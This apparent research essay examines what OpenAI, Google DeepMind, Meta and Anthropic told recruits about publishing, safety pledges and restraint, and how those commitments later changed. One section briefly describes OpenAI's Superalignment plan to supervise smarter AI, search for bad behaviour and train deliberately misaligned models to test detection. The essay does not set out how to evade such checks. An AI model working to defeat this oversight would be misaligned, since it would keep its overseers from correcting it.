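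In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI went from allowing that it might publish less to predicting that it would. It wrote that it currently published "most" of its AI research, but expected that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter made public the expectation that Sutskever had shared with three colleagues in January 2016. Anyone who joined after reading it had been warned to expect less publishing for safety or security reasons, but not for other reasons.

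The first big test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper but, as VentureBeat reported that year, withheld the training data, the training code and three of the four versions of the model because it feared people would abuse them. It then released the larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. This was close to what the founders had described in 2016, since OpenAI gave a safety reason and announced what it was withholding.

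Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says the worry about releasing GPT-2's weights was "misplaced" in retrospect, but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adapt. His judgment that the worry was mistaken is not evidence that it was insincere.

Competition later became a reason for secrecy. According to the trial log in KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, OpenAI removed the open-source commitment from its founding certificate in 2022, and Altman explained that it did not want to speed up competitors. The log is a reporter's loose paraphrase, so his explanation is less certain than the amendment.

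Openness, which Sutskever had valued in 2016 partly for attracting staff, could also serve a competitive purpose. In an email to the board on 1 October 2022, which Willison (2026) quotes from the trial record, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the start-up Stability or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

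When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the weights private. Its technical report also left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Xataka On dates the move to minimal technical detail to GPT-3, in 2020. That seems too early, because OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but described its size and training data in a long paper.

Staff have better grounds to complain about the GPT-4 decision than about the 2016 email. A recruit who had read the "About" page or the Charter would have expected OpenAI to keep secrets for safety, but not to protect a commercial lead. OpenAI could reply that the revenue paid for its mission, or that helping rivals catch up would make a dangerous race worse. Those arguments may be right, but they stretch "safety concerns" to cover almost any trade secret. OpenAI did at least state its reasons openly,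 as Brockman had said it would.

Few OpenAI employees have said publicly how they felt about either decision. The twelve who tried to file a brief in 2025 focused on control of the company, not publication. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Altman wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. Fortune (2025) reports that he added, "Not everyone at OpenAI shares this view". He didn't say who disagreed or why, and some may have opposed releasing weights because they thought it unsafe.

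That August, Fortune reported, OpenAI released its first language model with downloadable weights since GPT-2. People outside the company could run and adapt it, but releasing the weights is different from letting researchers publish how they build the most advanced systems.

Lawyers argued about openness at the 2026 trial, but the question was not settled. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Molo told jurors that Altman and Brockman had failed to open-source OpenAI's technology as its founding charter required. Savitt had said in his opening statement that there was no record of a promise to Musk to "open-source everything" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The certificate's wording supports Savitt about "everything", since OpenAI undertook only to "seek to" open-source its technology "when applicable", but it still committed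 OpenAI to trying.

### Publication limits at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind had built its reputation on published research, but in 2025 some of its scientists complained that publishing had become much harder. That April, the Financial Times cited seven current and former scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy under new internal rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers also found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in the company's products.

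Google had a strong commercial reason for the change. In 2017, its researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind OpenAI's GPT models. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Mora describes the delays as an attempt to stop rivals such as OpenAI from profiting from DeepMind's latest work. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the field.

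ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that staff told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer", and that some left directly because of it. The seven people who spoke are a tiny part of a laboratory that employs thousands, and frustrated researchers are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. But they were describing rules they had to follow at work, which are easier to describe accurately than an old conversation with a recruiter.

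Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, gave a similar account under his own name about a month before that report. He writes in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that he joined Google Brain in 2018 because it was by far the best place to do research "in an open environment". After Google merged Brain into DeepMind, he found it considerably harder to get papers approved. He writes that he kept publishing only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He wanted research on security flaws to be open by default, and papers to be free of publicity language and legal hedging. He thought DeepMind's leaders did not share those beliefs.

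Carlini doesn't say that anyone had promised him he could always publish. He had joined Google Brain, and the merger put him under leaders who hadn't hired him. His expectation was a psychological contract, based on how Brain worked when he chose it. His account is one-sided, because he kept the details of his internal complaints private.

Before joining Anthropic, he spent over twenty hours talking to people there, from co-founders to junior researchers. They told him that Anthropic treats its safety work as research and publishes it, but does not publish its work on training the best models and designing products. He admits that he received special treatment and doesn't know whether others could get the same assurances.

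A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people hired before 2023 believed they had come to do research, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". That complaint is broader than publishing, since a researcher moved onto a product might resent the change of work even if Google let them publish all of it.

Figures from Zeki Data, which tracks AI staff through public information, are consistent with the rules driving people away but don't prove it. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each departure in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter rules. It also coincided with other changes, including rivals' cash offers, falling morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

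Where the researchers went is also evidence against the idea that they left mainly to publish. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026 joined Anthropic, more than went anywhere else, and another 14% joined OpenAI. Neither company publishes how it builds its best models. Some of these researchers may have wanted to publish safety work, as Carlini did, but many evidently accepted secrecy to get something else they wanted.

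Meta's staff have said much less publicly about limits on papers, and the clearest evidence of openness there concerns model weights. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch, the candidate whose pay cut had worried Brockman ten years earlier, put off leaving until Meta had launched a new family of open-source models. A company can release weights and still stop its researchers from explaining how they made them. Releasing models also hadn't given Meta an obvious advantage in keeping staff. By Zeki's count, Meta hired three researchers and engineers for each one who left in 2025, while Anthropic hired 22.

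## Safety first: a measurable pledge and the accounts of staff who left

OpenAI told recruits from the start that safety came before openness, but it rarely told them what it would do, or give up, to put safety first. Altman's 2015 plan to mention a safety rule in researchers' contracts apparently came to nothing. In July 2023 the company made a much more specific commitment when it promised a stated share of its computing power to one safety problem. In the same announcement, it asked researchers to join the company and work on that problem.

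### The announcement of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. The team was to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI thought such systems might arrive within the decade and might even cause human extinction, and it admitted that it had no way to control them. Its training methods relied on human supervision, and people can't reliably supervise a superintelligence.

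The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do the rest of the work. When training it on tasks that people find hard to judge, they would use other AI systems to help judge its work. They would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, they would train misaligned models to test whether their methods detected the misalignment. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, and said it might fail.

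All of this needed a great deal of computing power, or "compute", which mostly means time on specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

The announcement was also a job advertisement. It ended with links to openings for research engineers and scientists. OpenAI particularly wanted machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, and told them, "This is your time to make the switch!" The reserved compute would have mattered to them, because researchers need GPUs to run large experiments and few employers had many to offer. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported.

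This pledge was much closer to a promise than anything else OpenAI is known to have told recruits about safety. It had a number and a deadline, and it concerned something the company controlled. The team's two leaders signed it, and one of them, Sutskever, was also OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, so a candidate had good reason to think the two spoke for the company.

### Twenty per cent of what, and by when

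The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike left them out of his tweet, so a reader who saw only the tweet could easily have thought the team would get a fifth of all the compute OpenAI ever bought.

The timing was even less clear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned how the company meant to calculate the amount. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth.

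These differences matter a lot if a company is growing quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and ten times as much by the fourth year. The table shows how much compute safety research would get under each interpretation.

| Interpretation | First year | Fourth year | Share of all compute in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 amount every year | 20 units | 20 units | 2% |
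| 5% of the July 2023 amount every year | 5 units | 5 units | 0.5% |
| 1% for three years, then the rest of the 20% | 1 unit | 17 units | 1.7% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20 units | 200 units | 20% |

The first three rows all fit the published wording, and in each of them safety research ends up with 2% or less of the company's compute. The fourth row fits Leike's tweet but not the announcement. Tenfold growth is only an illustration. If the company's total compute grows by a factor of n, a fixed amount that starts as 20% of the total falls to 20%/n. OpenAI could therefore have kept its pledge exactly while safety research received a steadily smaller share of its compute.

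The announcement is also unclear about who would get the compute. OpenAI introduced the new team in the opening lines and then said it was dedicating 20% of its compute "to this effort". Further down, it said the compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many other teams to contribute. Read strictly, OpenAI promised the compute for work on the problem, whichever team did it. But most of the people working on the problem were going to be in the new team, and a candidate applying to join would naturally have assumed that the compute was for the team.

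### What the team received

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

A few days later Kahn reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Six people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI never set the 20% aside. They said the team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra GPU time between reviews, known as "flex" compute, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved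 in the decisions. Neither they nor the company responded to Kahn.

The team did publish some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's six sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity, so readers can't tell how many had belonged to the team or whether any had a grudge. But Leike supported part of their account under his own name. When he resigned, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", though he didn't mention the 20%.

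Two years later, an investigation by The New Yorker found that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, and on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's April 2026 summary. Tech Brew doesn't say whether this was a share of the July 2023 amount or of the growing total. If the total had doubled, 2% of it would have equalled 4% of the July 2023 amount. For 2% to have equalled the promised 20%, the total would have had to grow tenfold in the ten months that the team existed, which is hard to believe. The two investigations may share some sources, so they may not be fully independent.

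Even so, there is strong evidence that the team received far less compute than OpenAI pledged. The figure is below the 5% a year the team would have received if the pledge had been spread evenly, unless OpenAI's total compute had grown at least two and a half times by then. It fits the pledge comfortably only if nearly all the compute was due in the fourth year, and OpenAI disbanded the team in the first year.

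It is harder to tell whether OpenAI meant the pledge when it made it. Five of Kahn's sources said that the problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped coming to work. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. If these sources are right, the company's leaders may have intended to honour the pledge until they fell out with Sutskever, who had championed it. One source disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If that is right, the leaders promised the compute without ever making a plan to supply it. The lack of any agreed method of calculation also suggests that they had no plan, because OpenAI would have needed to know how much a fifth of its compute was in order to set it aside.

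### OpenAI's answer

In July 2024 Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, and four colleagues wrote to Altman. In the letter, which Schatz's office published, they asked what steps the company was taking to provide the 20% and, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was devoting to safety research.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold the promise, according to NDTV. He wrote that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety work across the whole company, not for one team. He did not say in the letter how much any of this work had received. Altman wrote on social media the next day that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

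This reply is partly right, because OpenAI did say in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But they were to contribute to aligning superintelligence, which is narrower than safety. OpenAI also said there that the new team's work was "in addition to" its existing work to make products such as ChatGPT safer and prevent misuse. If that product work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it would have done anyway. Compute spent on making a chatbot refuse dangerous questions would have been of little use to a researcher who joined in autumn 2023 to work on superintelligence.

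The four years also don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI can still say that it has not missed its deadline. The pledge looked easy to measure when OpenAI made it, but nobody outside the company can check its progress without figures for the compute it had in July 2023 and the compute it has used for safety since.

None of the former staff whose accounts are public has said they took the job because of the 20% pledge. Most of the original team already worked at OpenAI, so for them the pledge was a reason to stay or change teams. The recruits it might have misled are those who answered the advertisement between July 2023 and May 2024, and they have said very little.

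### The promise to help a competitor

OpenAI had made an older and more dramatic safety commitment in its Charter. If a careful rival neared AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and help it instead. OpenAI feared that a race in the last stage of development would leave no time for precautions. It said it would settle the details in separate agreements, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

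Several things would have to happen before the clause applied:

- Another project would have to be ahead of OpenAI.
- It would have to be close to AGI, with perhaps a 50% chance of getting there within two years.
- OpenAI would have to accept that the project shared its values and took safety seriously.
- The two organisations would have to agree on terms.

OpenAI would make nearly all of these judgments itself while deciding whether to give up its own business. A company that wanted to avoid helping a rival could always conclude that the rival was not careful enough or not close enough. Still, the clause is unusually concrete for a statement of principles, because it commits OpenAI to doing something very expensive and gives a rough probability at which it would have to start.

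OpenAI presented the clause as a serious constraint. Its early 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause alongside the cap on investors' returns as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives "with a good outcome". The twelve former employees likewise said in their 2025 brief that the company consistently presented the Charter's commitments as binding. A recruit who read the clause in the Charter and again in the essay would have had good reason to think that OpenAI meant it.

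Notes kept by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, suggest that the clause was weaker than it looked. Tech Brew, citing The New Yorker's investigation, reports that preserving the clause was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal was closing, he learned that Microsoft had received the power to veto any such merger with a rival.

If the notes are accurate, Microsoft, as an investor, could have blocked the kind of merger that the clause might require, while OpenAI kept showing recruits the clause without mentioning the veto. That would have been misleading even though the Charter's wording had not changed. Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest competitor, which gives him a reason to think badly of it. However, he had no rival company when he wrote the notes, and the contract could confirm the terms of the investment. The veto covered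 mergers, so OpenAI might still have been free to stop competing or to share research without Microsoft's permission.

OpenAI has never announced that it has dropped the clause, and the Charter was still on its website with the original wording in June 2026. But Altman left the clause out of the principles he published that April. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would "need to collaborate" with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. An expectation of temporary collaboration is much weaker than a commitment to stop competing. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compared the two documents and found that the 2018 Charter emphasized long-term risks, whereas the new principles put more weight on AI's present economic and social effects.

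Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be open about "when, how, and why" its principles changed, but he did not explain what had happened to the clause. Someone joining now can read the Charter and the 2026 principles on the same website but cannot tell which would apply if a competitor pulled ahead.

### What departed staff say about joining

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman for their New Yorker investigation. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that the researchers most able to build advanced AI were also among the most frightened of it. Many of their interviewees said Altman recruited these researchers by telling them he was as scared as they were. Farrow said the rest of the pitch was roughly that a nonprofit might not pay as much as Google, but its staff would be the good guys.

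Both reporters paraphrased what their sources remembered, and neither traced a particular sentence to a particular dinner or email. But the description matches the drafts of the 2015 launch announcement, in which the founders admitted that the pay was low and appealed to the goal instead.

Former OpenAI safety staff who have spoken under their own names have said much more about why they left than about what they were told when they joined.

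| Person | Joined | Date of the account | What they said | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | 2018 | October 2024 | Neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI | His judgment on leaving |
| Steven Adler | About 2020 | January 2025 | The pace of AI development terrified him | His fear about the whole industry |
| Jan Leike | 2021 | May 2024 | He had expected OpenAI to be the best place for his research | His own expectation |
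| William Saunders | 2021 | September 2024 | He had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself | His judgment on leaving |
| Rosie Campbell | 2021 | May 2026 | The mission to benefit humanity had attracted her | Her own motive |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2022 | May 2024 | He had hoped OpenAI would become more responsible as it got closer to AGI | His own hope |

None of these six statements repeats the words of a recruiter.

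Leike came closest to describing a bargain. He wrote in a thread that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be "the best place in the world to do this research", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for quite some time and finally reached a breaking point. In his view, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This is a serious charge from someone who had run the company's alignment work, but it concerns how OpenAI changed, not how it recruited him. At the end of the thread, which Goldman (2024) quoted, he told the remaining staff that they could still bring about "the cultural change that's needed".

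Kokotajlo told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly. He also said he had joined hoping that the company would become more responsible, which suggests that he didn't think it was responsible enough already and knowingly took a chance on it. He can fairly say that OpenAI disappointed him, but that is a different complaint from saying it deceived him.

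Saunders testified before a Senate subcommittee, so his account is more formal than a social media post, though no opposing lawyer questioned him. Brundage's essay on his departure applied his view to OpenAI's competitors as well, so it is hardly a complaint about a broken promise. Adler's posts on X were also about a race between companies. All three accounts are useful evidence of how safety staff saw OpenAI by 2024, but they contain almost nothing about what its recruiters had told them several years earlier.

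One reason for this gap may be that journalists and senators asked about the resignations, which were the news. Another may be that nobody needed to promise these people anything. They had worried about AI before they applied, OpenAI was one of very few places where they could work on the problem with the most advanced models, and it had published statements that addressed their concerns.

A new collection of such accounts isn't necessarily new evidence. "The OpenAI Files", which Fortune (2025) described, is a report by two nonprofit watchdogs that brings together legal documents, press coverage and accounts by insiders. It is a convenient guide to what people had already said, but many of its accounts come from the same few people, and repeating their statements doesn't make them more likely to be true.

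### Sworn testimony in May 2026

Campbell is the only person in the table who testified before the jury in Musk's case. His lawyers called her on 7 May 2026. She said that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her, and that while she worked there the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products, according to Piedmont Exedra.

She had been on the AGI Readiness team, which considered the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The team was particularly worried that a few companies could end up with most of the power AI brings. She also worried about the board that took over after Altman's return in November 2023, because she thought its new members had less safety experience than the directors they replaced.

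At the end of 2024 OpenAI told Campbell that it was dissolving her team. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left. She said that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission if nobody did that kind of work. Piedmont Exedra also reported that OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team at that time, but Kahn's article had reported the end of that team seven months earlier. Either Campbell or the reporter probably conflated the two events.

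On cross-examination, a lawyer asked her whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous amounts of compute, like the compute OpenAI received through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

The Charter's argument that OpenAI had to work at the leading edge counts against Campbell's answer. Anyone who read it before joining knew that OpenAI meant to build the most advanced systems, which takes a lot of compute. Leike's complaint that his safety team had too little compute also counts against her answer, because it suggests that safety work needs compute too. Campbell could reply that her own team studied risks and institutions, which takes few GPUs, and that a laboratory can do valuable safety work without selling anything. But OpenAI never told recruits that it planned to be that kind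 of laboratory.

Her answers on other subjects were less helpful to Musk. According to an unsigned court report on SarkariForms, a poor source but the fullest account of these answers, she had signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return. She explained that she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft without him, and she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. She also said that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. About half of her team left OpenAI instead of taking other jobs there, according to the same report.

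The letter is consistent with what she said about products, since people often support the less bad of two options. But it shows that in November 2023, when OpenAI had already been selling ChatGPT subscriptions for months, she still thought the company was worth saving with Altman in charge. Her disappointment seems to have grown afterwards, and her testimony is better evidence of a change in the company than of a false pitch in 2021. She described what drew her to OpenAI but did not say that anyone had promised her it would stay focused on research.

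The jury also heard a recorded deposition from McCauley, a former OpenAI director. She said that when she joined the board in 2018 she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure that was meant "to resist pressure from investors". By 2023, she said, the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them. If the board couldn't find out what was happening, it was less able to protect safety than the recruits who relied on it knew.

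OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified in her deposition that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. This bears on "safety first" more directly than any remark about culture, because a company either follows a rule that every model must be reviewed or it doesn't. But her testimony was about whether Altman had been honest with her, and it leaves open whether the model was released without a review. Murati also has her own reasons to blame someone else for OpenAI's safety problems, since she now runs a competing company and is one of the executives whom Kahn's sources connected with the refusals of compute.

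### The argument that OpenAI had to adapt

Altman gave the main argument for the defence when he testified on 12 May 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he said only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop AI that is both safe and powerful. On this view, products funded the mission that attracted people like Campbell rather than displacing it.

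The need to raise money is a good answer to someone who objects to products as such, but a weaker answer to Leike and the people who spoke to Kahn. They complained that OpenAI's leaders refused to give them the compute they had been promised, even though the company had more of it than ever. The need for money can't explain why the safety team's requests were repeatedly turned down in the quarterly budget, unless granting them would have left the company short of money. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have publicly claimed that it would.

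Altman and Brockman had defended a different kind of change in May 2024, in their reply to Leike. They thanked him and agreed that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work". They described an approach based on rigorous testing, good security and a close link between safety research and developing new models. Kahn saw this as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing the ones OpenAI was building at the time.

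Studying real systems could be the better way to make AI safe, because researchers learn a great deal from them and a theory about machines that don't exist yet is hard to check. There is a similar case for moving safety staff into the main research organisation. A separate team can be outvoted when managers allocate GPUs, while people who work beside a model's developers may have more influence on it. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this possibility seriously, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

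Events since then have given those critics some support. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI has closed most of its safety teams. When the New Yorker reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes that could end humanity, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's reply is weak evidence about a company with thousands of employees, but Altman's own comments are stronger evidence. He told the magazine that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, and that the company would keep running "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". However, his April 2026 principles commit the company to continuing its technical work on alignment.

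Marantz and Farrow disagree slightly about what this change implies about the original pitch. Marantz thinks Altman was either lying when he warned that AI could kill everyone or is lying now when he dismisses that fear. Farrow thinks Altman usually believes what he is saying when he says it. Altman says he has had to adapt as circumstances changed. The interviewer, David Remnick, suggested that research might have made Altman less worried. Marantz replied that Altman could have argued this but hadn't, and had instead begun using "alignment" for milder problems, such as apps that tempt people to waste time.

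Farrow's explanation seems the most likely of these, and in some ways it is the least comforting for a recruit. A frightened researcher who asked Altman about safety in 2016 may have received a completely sincere answer, but needed to know whether he would still give it once safety required sacrifices.

OpenAI can defend its change of method more easily than its treatment of the people it hired to pursue the old one. In July 2023 it told candidates that existing techniques would not work on superintelligence, that the field needed breakthroughs, and that it was devoting four years and a fifth of its compute to finding them. Someone who left another career that autumn to make "the switch" was looking for a new assignment by May 2024.

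## Pitches at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each attracted people partly with claims about restraint. Some people who dealt with Anthropic in its early years say they understood that it would not advance the "frontier", meaning the capabilities of the best existing AI systems. In 2023 Anthropic published conditions under which it would stop training new models. DeepMind's leaders said that militaries would not get its technology. Both laboratories have since loosened these limits, so comparing them with OpenAI helps show whether OpenAI was unusual in stating its principles firmly while keeping the power to change them.

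### Whether Anthropic said it would stay behind

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and then built the same kind of model, arguing that safety research needs the most capable systems. Someone who feared a race between laboratories could accept this only if Anthropic avoided making the race faster. In a March 2023 essay on its approach to safety, the company wrote that it generally kept its capabilities research unpublished because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had trained the first version of its language model, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it. The essay described Anthropic's aims and its conduct so far, but did not rule out releasing the best model in the world.

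Dario Amodei, the chief executive, seems to have gone further in private. One person who talked to him for a while in late October 2022 later wrote online that they came away thinking Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for its own safety research. They also thought it would give the public only "second-best" models, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up. The first two generations of Claude seemed to fit that policy.

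The other much-cited listener is Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor. According to critics of Anthropic, a conversation with Amodei left him believing that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that Opus, the largest version, beat its competitors on most common tests and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Some readers took this as an admission that the company had broken its word, and a few accused its staff of lying about their plans.

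Defenders of the release replied that Opus had barely advanced the frontier. They said that, apart from one test of graduate-level science questions, it scored little better than the year-old original GPT-4 and worse than a newer version. Whether that answers the complaint depends on what Anthropic is supposed to have said, and at least four accounts of that were circulating.

| What people understood | Where the account comes from | Whether releasing Opus was consistent with it |
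|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would release only second-best models | Someone who talked to Amodei in October 2022 | No, if Opus was the best model on the market |
| No launch would "meaningfully" advance the frontier | Moskovitz's belief, as others reported it | Arguably, since any lead over GPT-4 was small |
| Anthropic would stay at the frontier without pushing it forward much | An outsider's reconstruction of its plans up to mid-2022 | Probably |
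| Anthropic did not wish to speed up progress | The company's essay of March 2023 | The release alone can't settle it |

People can easily drop a word like "meaningfully" when they repeat a conversation. A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post defending the release, warned that a "telephone game" was under way and that similar-sounding sentences could mean very different things. The commenter also complained that Anthropic itself needed to communicate more clearly.

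Only the October 2022 account is first-hand, and it records an impression rather than Amodei's words. However, an Anthropic employee who joined in 2023, and had been closely involved in the AI safety community since before the company existed, had "basically never heard of this" until Claude 3 came out. Another participant replied that a different Anthropic employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022. That colleague did not want to be quoted in public, so the participant sent the quotation privately to the first employee, who said the participant had described it wrongly.

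Amodei probably told some people in 2022 that Anthropic did not plan to be the first to release more powerful models. The listener's account and Moskovitz's reported belief both support this, and Amodei had the authority to describe the company's plans. But the statement seems more like an intention than a promise, and it is unclear how many recruits heard it. No early employee appears to have said publicly, under their own name, that a recruiter told them this, and no offer letter or recruiting email containing it has come to light.

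Anthropic may have changed its plan. One outside observer guessed that the company abandoned it in late 2022 or early 2023, around the time ChatGPT came out and competition intensified. If so, Amodei could have been sincere in October 2022, and the fair complaint would be that Anthropic let people keep believing in the old plan. The company did not announce that it had dropped such a plan, and someone who accepted a job in 2023 after hearing about it second-hand would have had no easy way to find out.

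### The written pledge to pause

Anthropic put its next commitment in writing, in the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023, which every candidate could read. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safety measures each one required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures.

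This was more definite than "safety comes first" or anything Amodei is reported to have said about the frontier, because it named an action and a condition. But Anthropic would still judge whether its own safety measures were adequate. From the first version of the policy, its board could also approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of the directors. A careful candidate in 2023 would have read the policy as a provisional rule.

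The company had used that freedom before 2026. In 2023 it committed to defining the fourth of its safety levels by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards without having published a full definition of the fourth. When a journalist asked why, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company had changed the rule before it applied, so it had not broken the policy then in force. That might not reassure someone who had joined because of the 2023 wording.

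On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version and dropped the commitment to pause. It gave several reasons:

- The industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for, according to Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*.
- If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe.
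- Competition had increased and effective regulation was missing, as the company told Business Insider in a statement that Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports.
- An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

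The argument about the weakest developers is serious, because a careful company that paused alone might lose its influence and delay dangerous systems very little. But Anthropic had competitors in September 2023 too, and the possibility that they would not stop was always the obvious objection to a unilateral pause. People make binding commitments because they expect to want to break them later. If Anthropic's commitment depended on other companies doing the same, candidates needed to know that when they read it. The original policy did have some of its intended influence. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

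Anthropic replaced the pledge mostly with a system of disclosure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out recommendations for the whole industry, then the company's own safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review. An appendix contains commitments related to competitors. Staff and outsiders may now learn more about the risks, but the company no longer promises to stop by itself. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy, five of them that year, so people joining now cannot count on any particular clause lasting.

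Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. More precisely, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause before it had publicly acknowledged that the condition for pausing was met, so it didn't fail to pause when it said it would. But it did remove an assurance that someone may have based a career decision on, at about the time when competition had made that assurance harder to keep.

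No current or former Anthropic employee appears to have said publicly that they joined because of the pause pledge. It presumably mattered to some recruits, since the company's reputation for caution was one of its main attractions and the policy was the most concrete expression of that caution. The assurances that Carlini says he received before joining were about publishing research.

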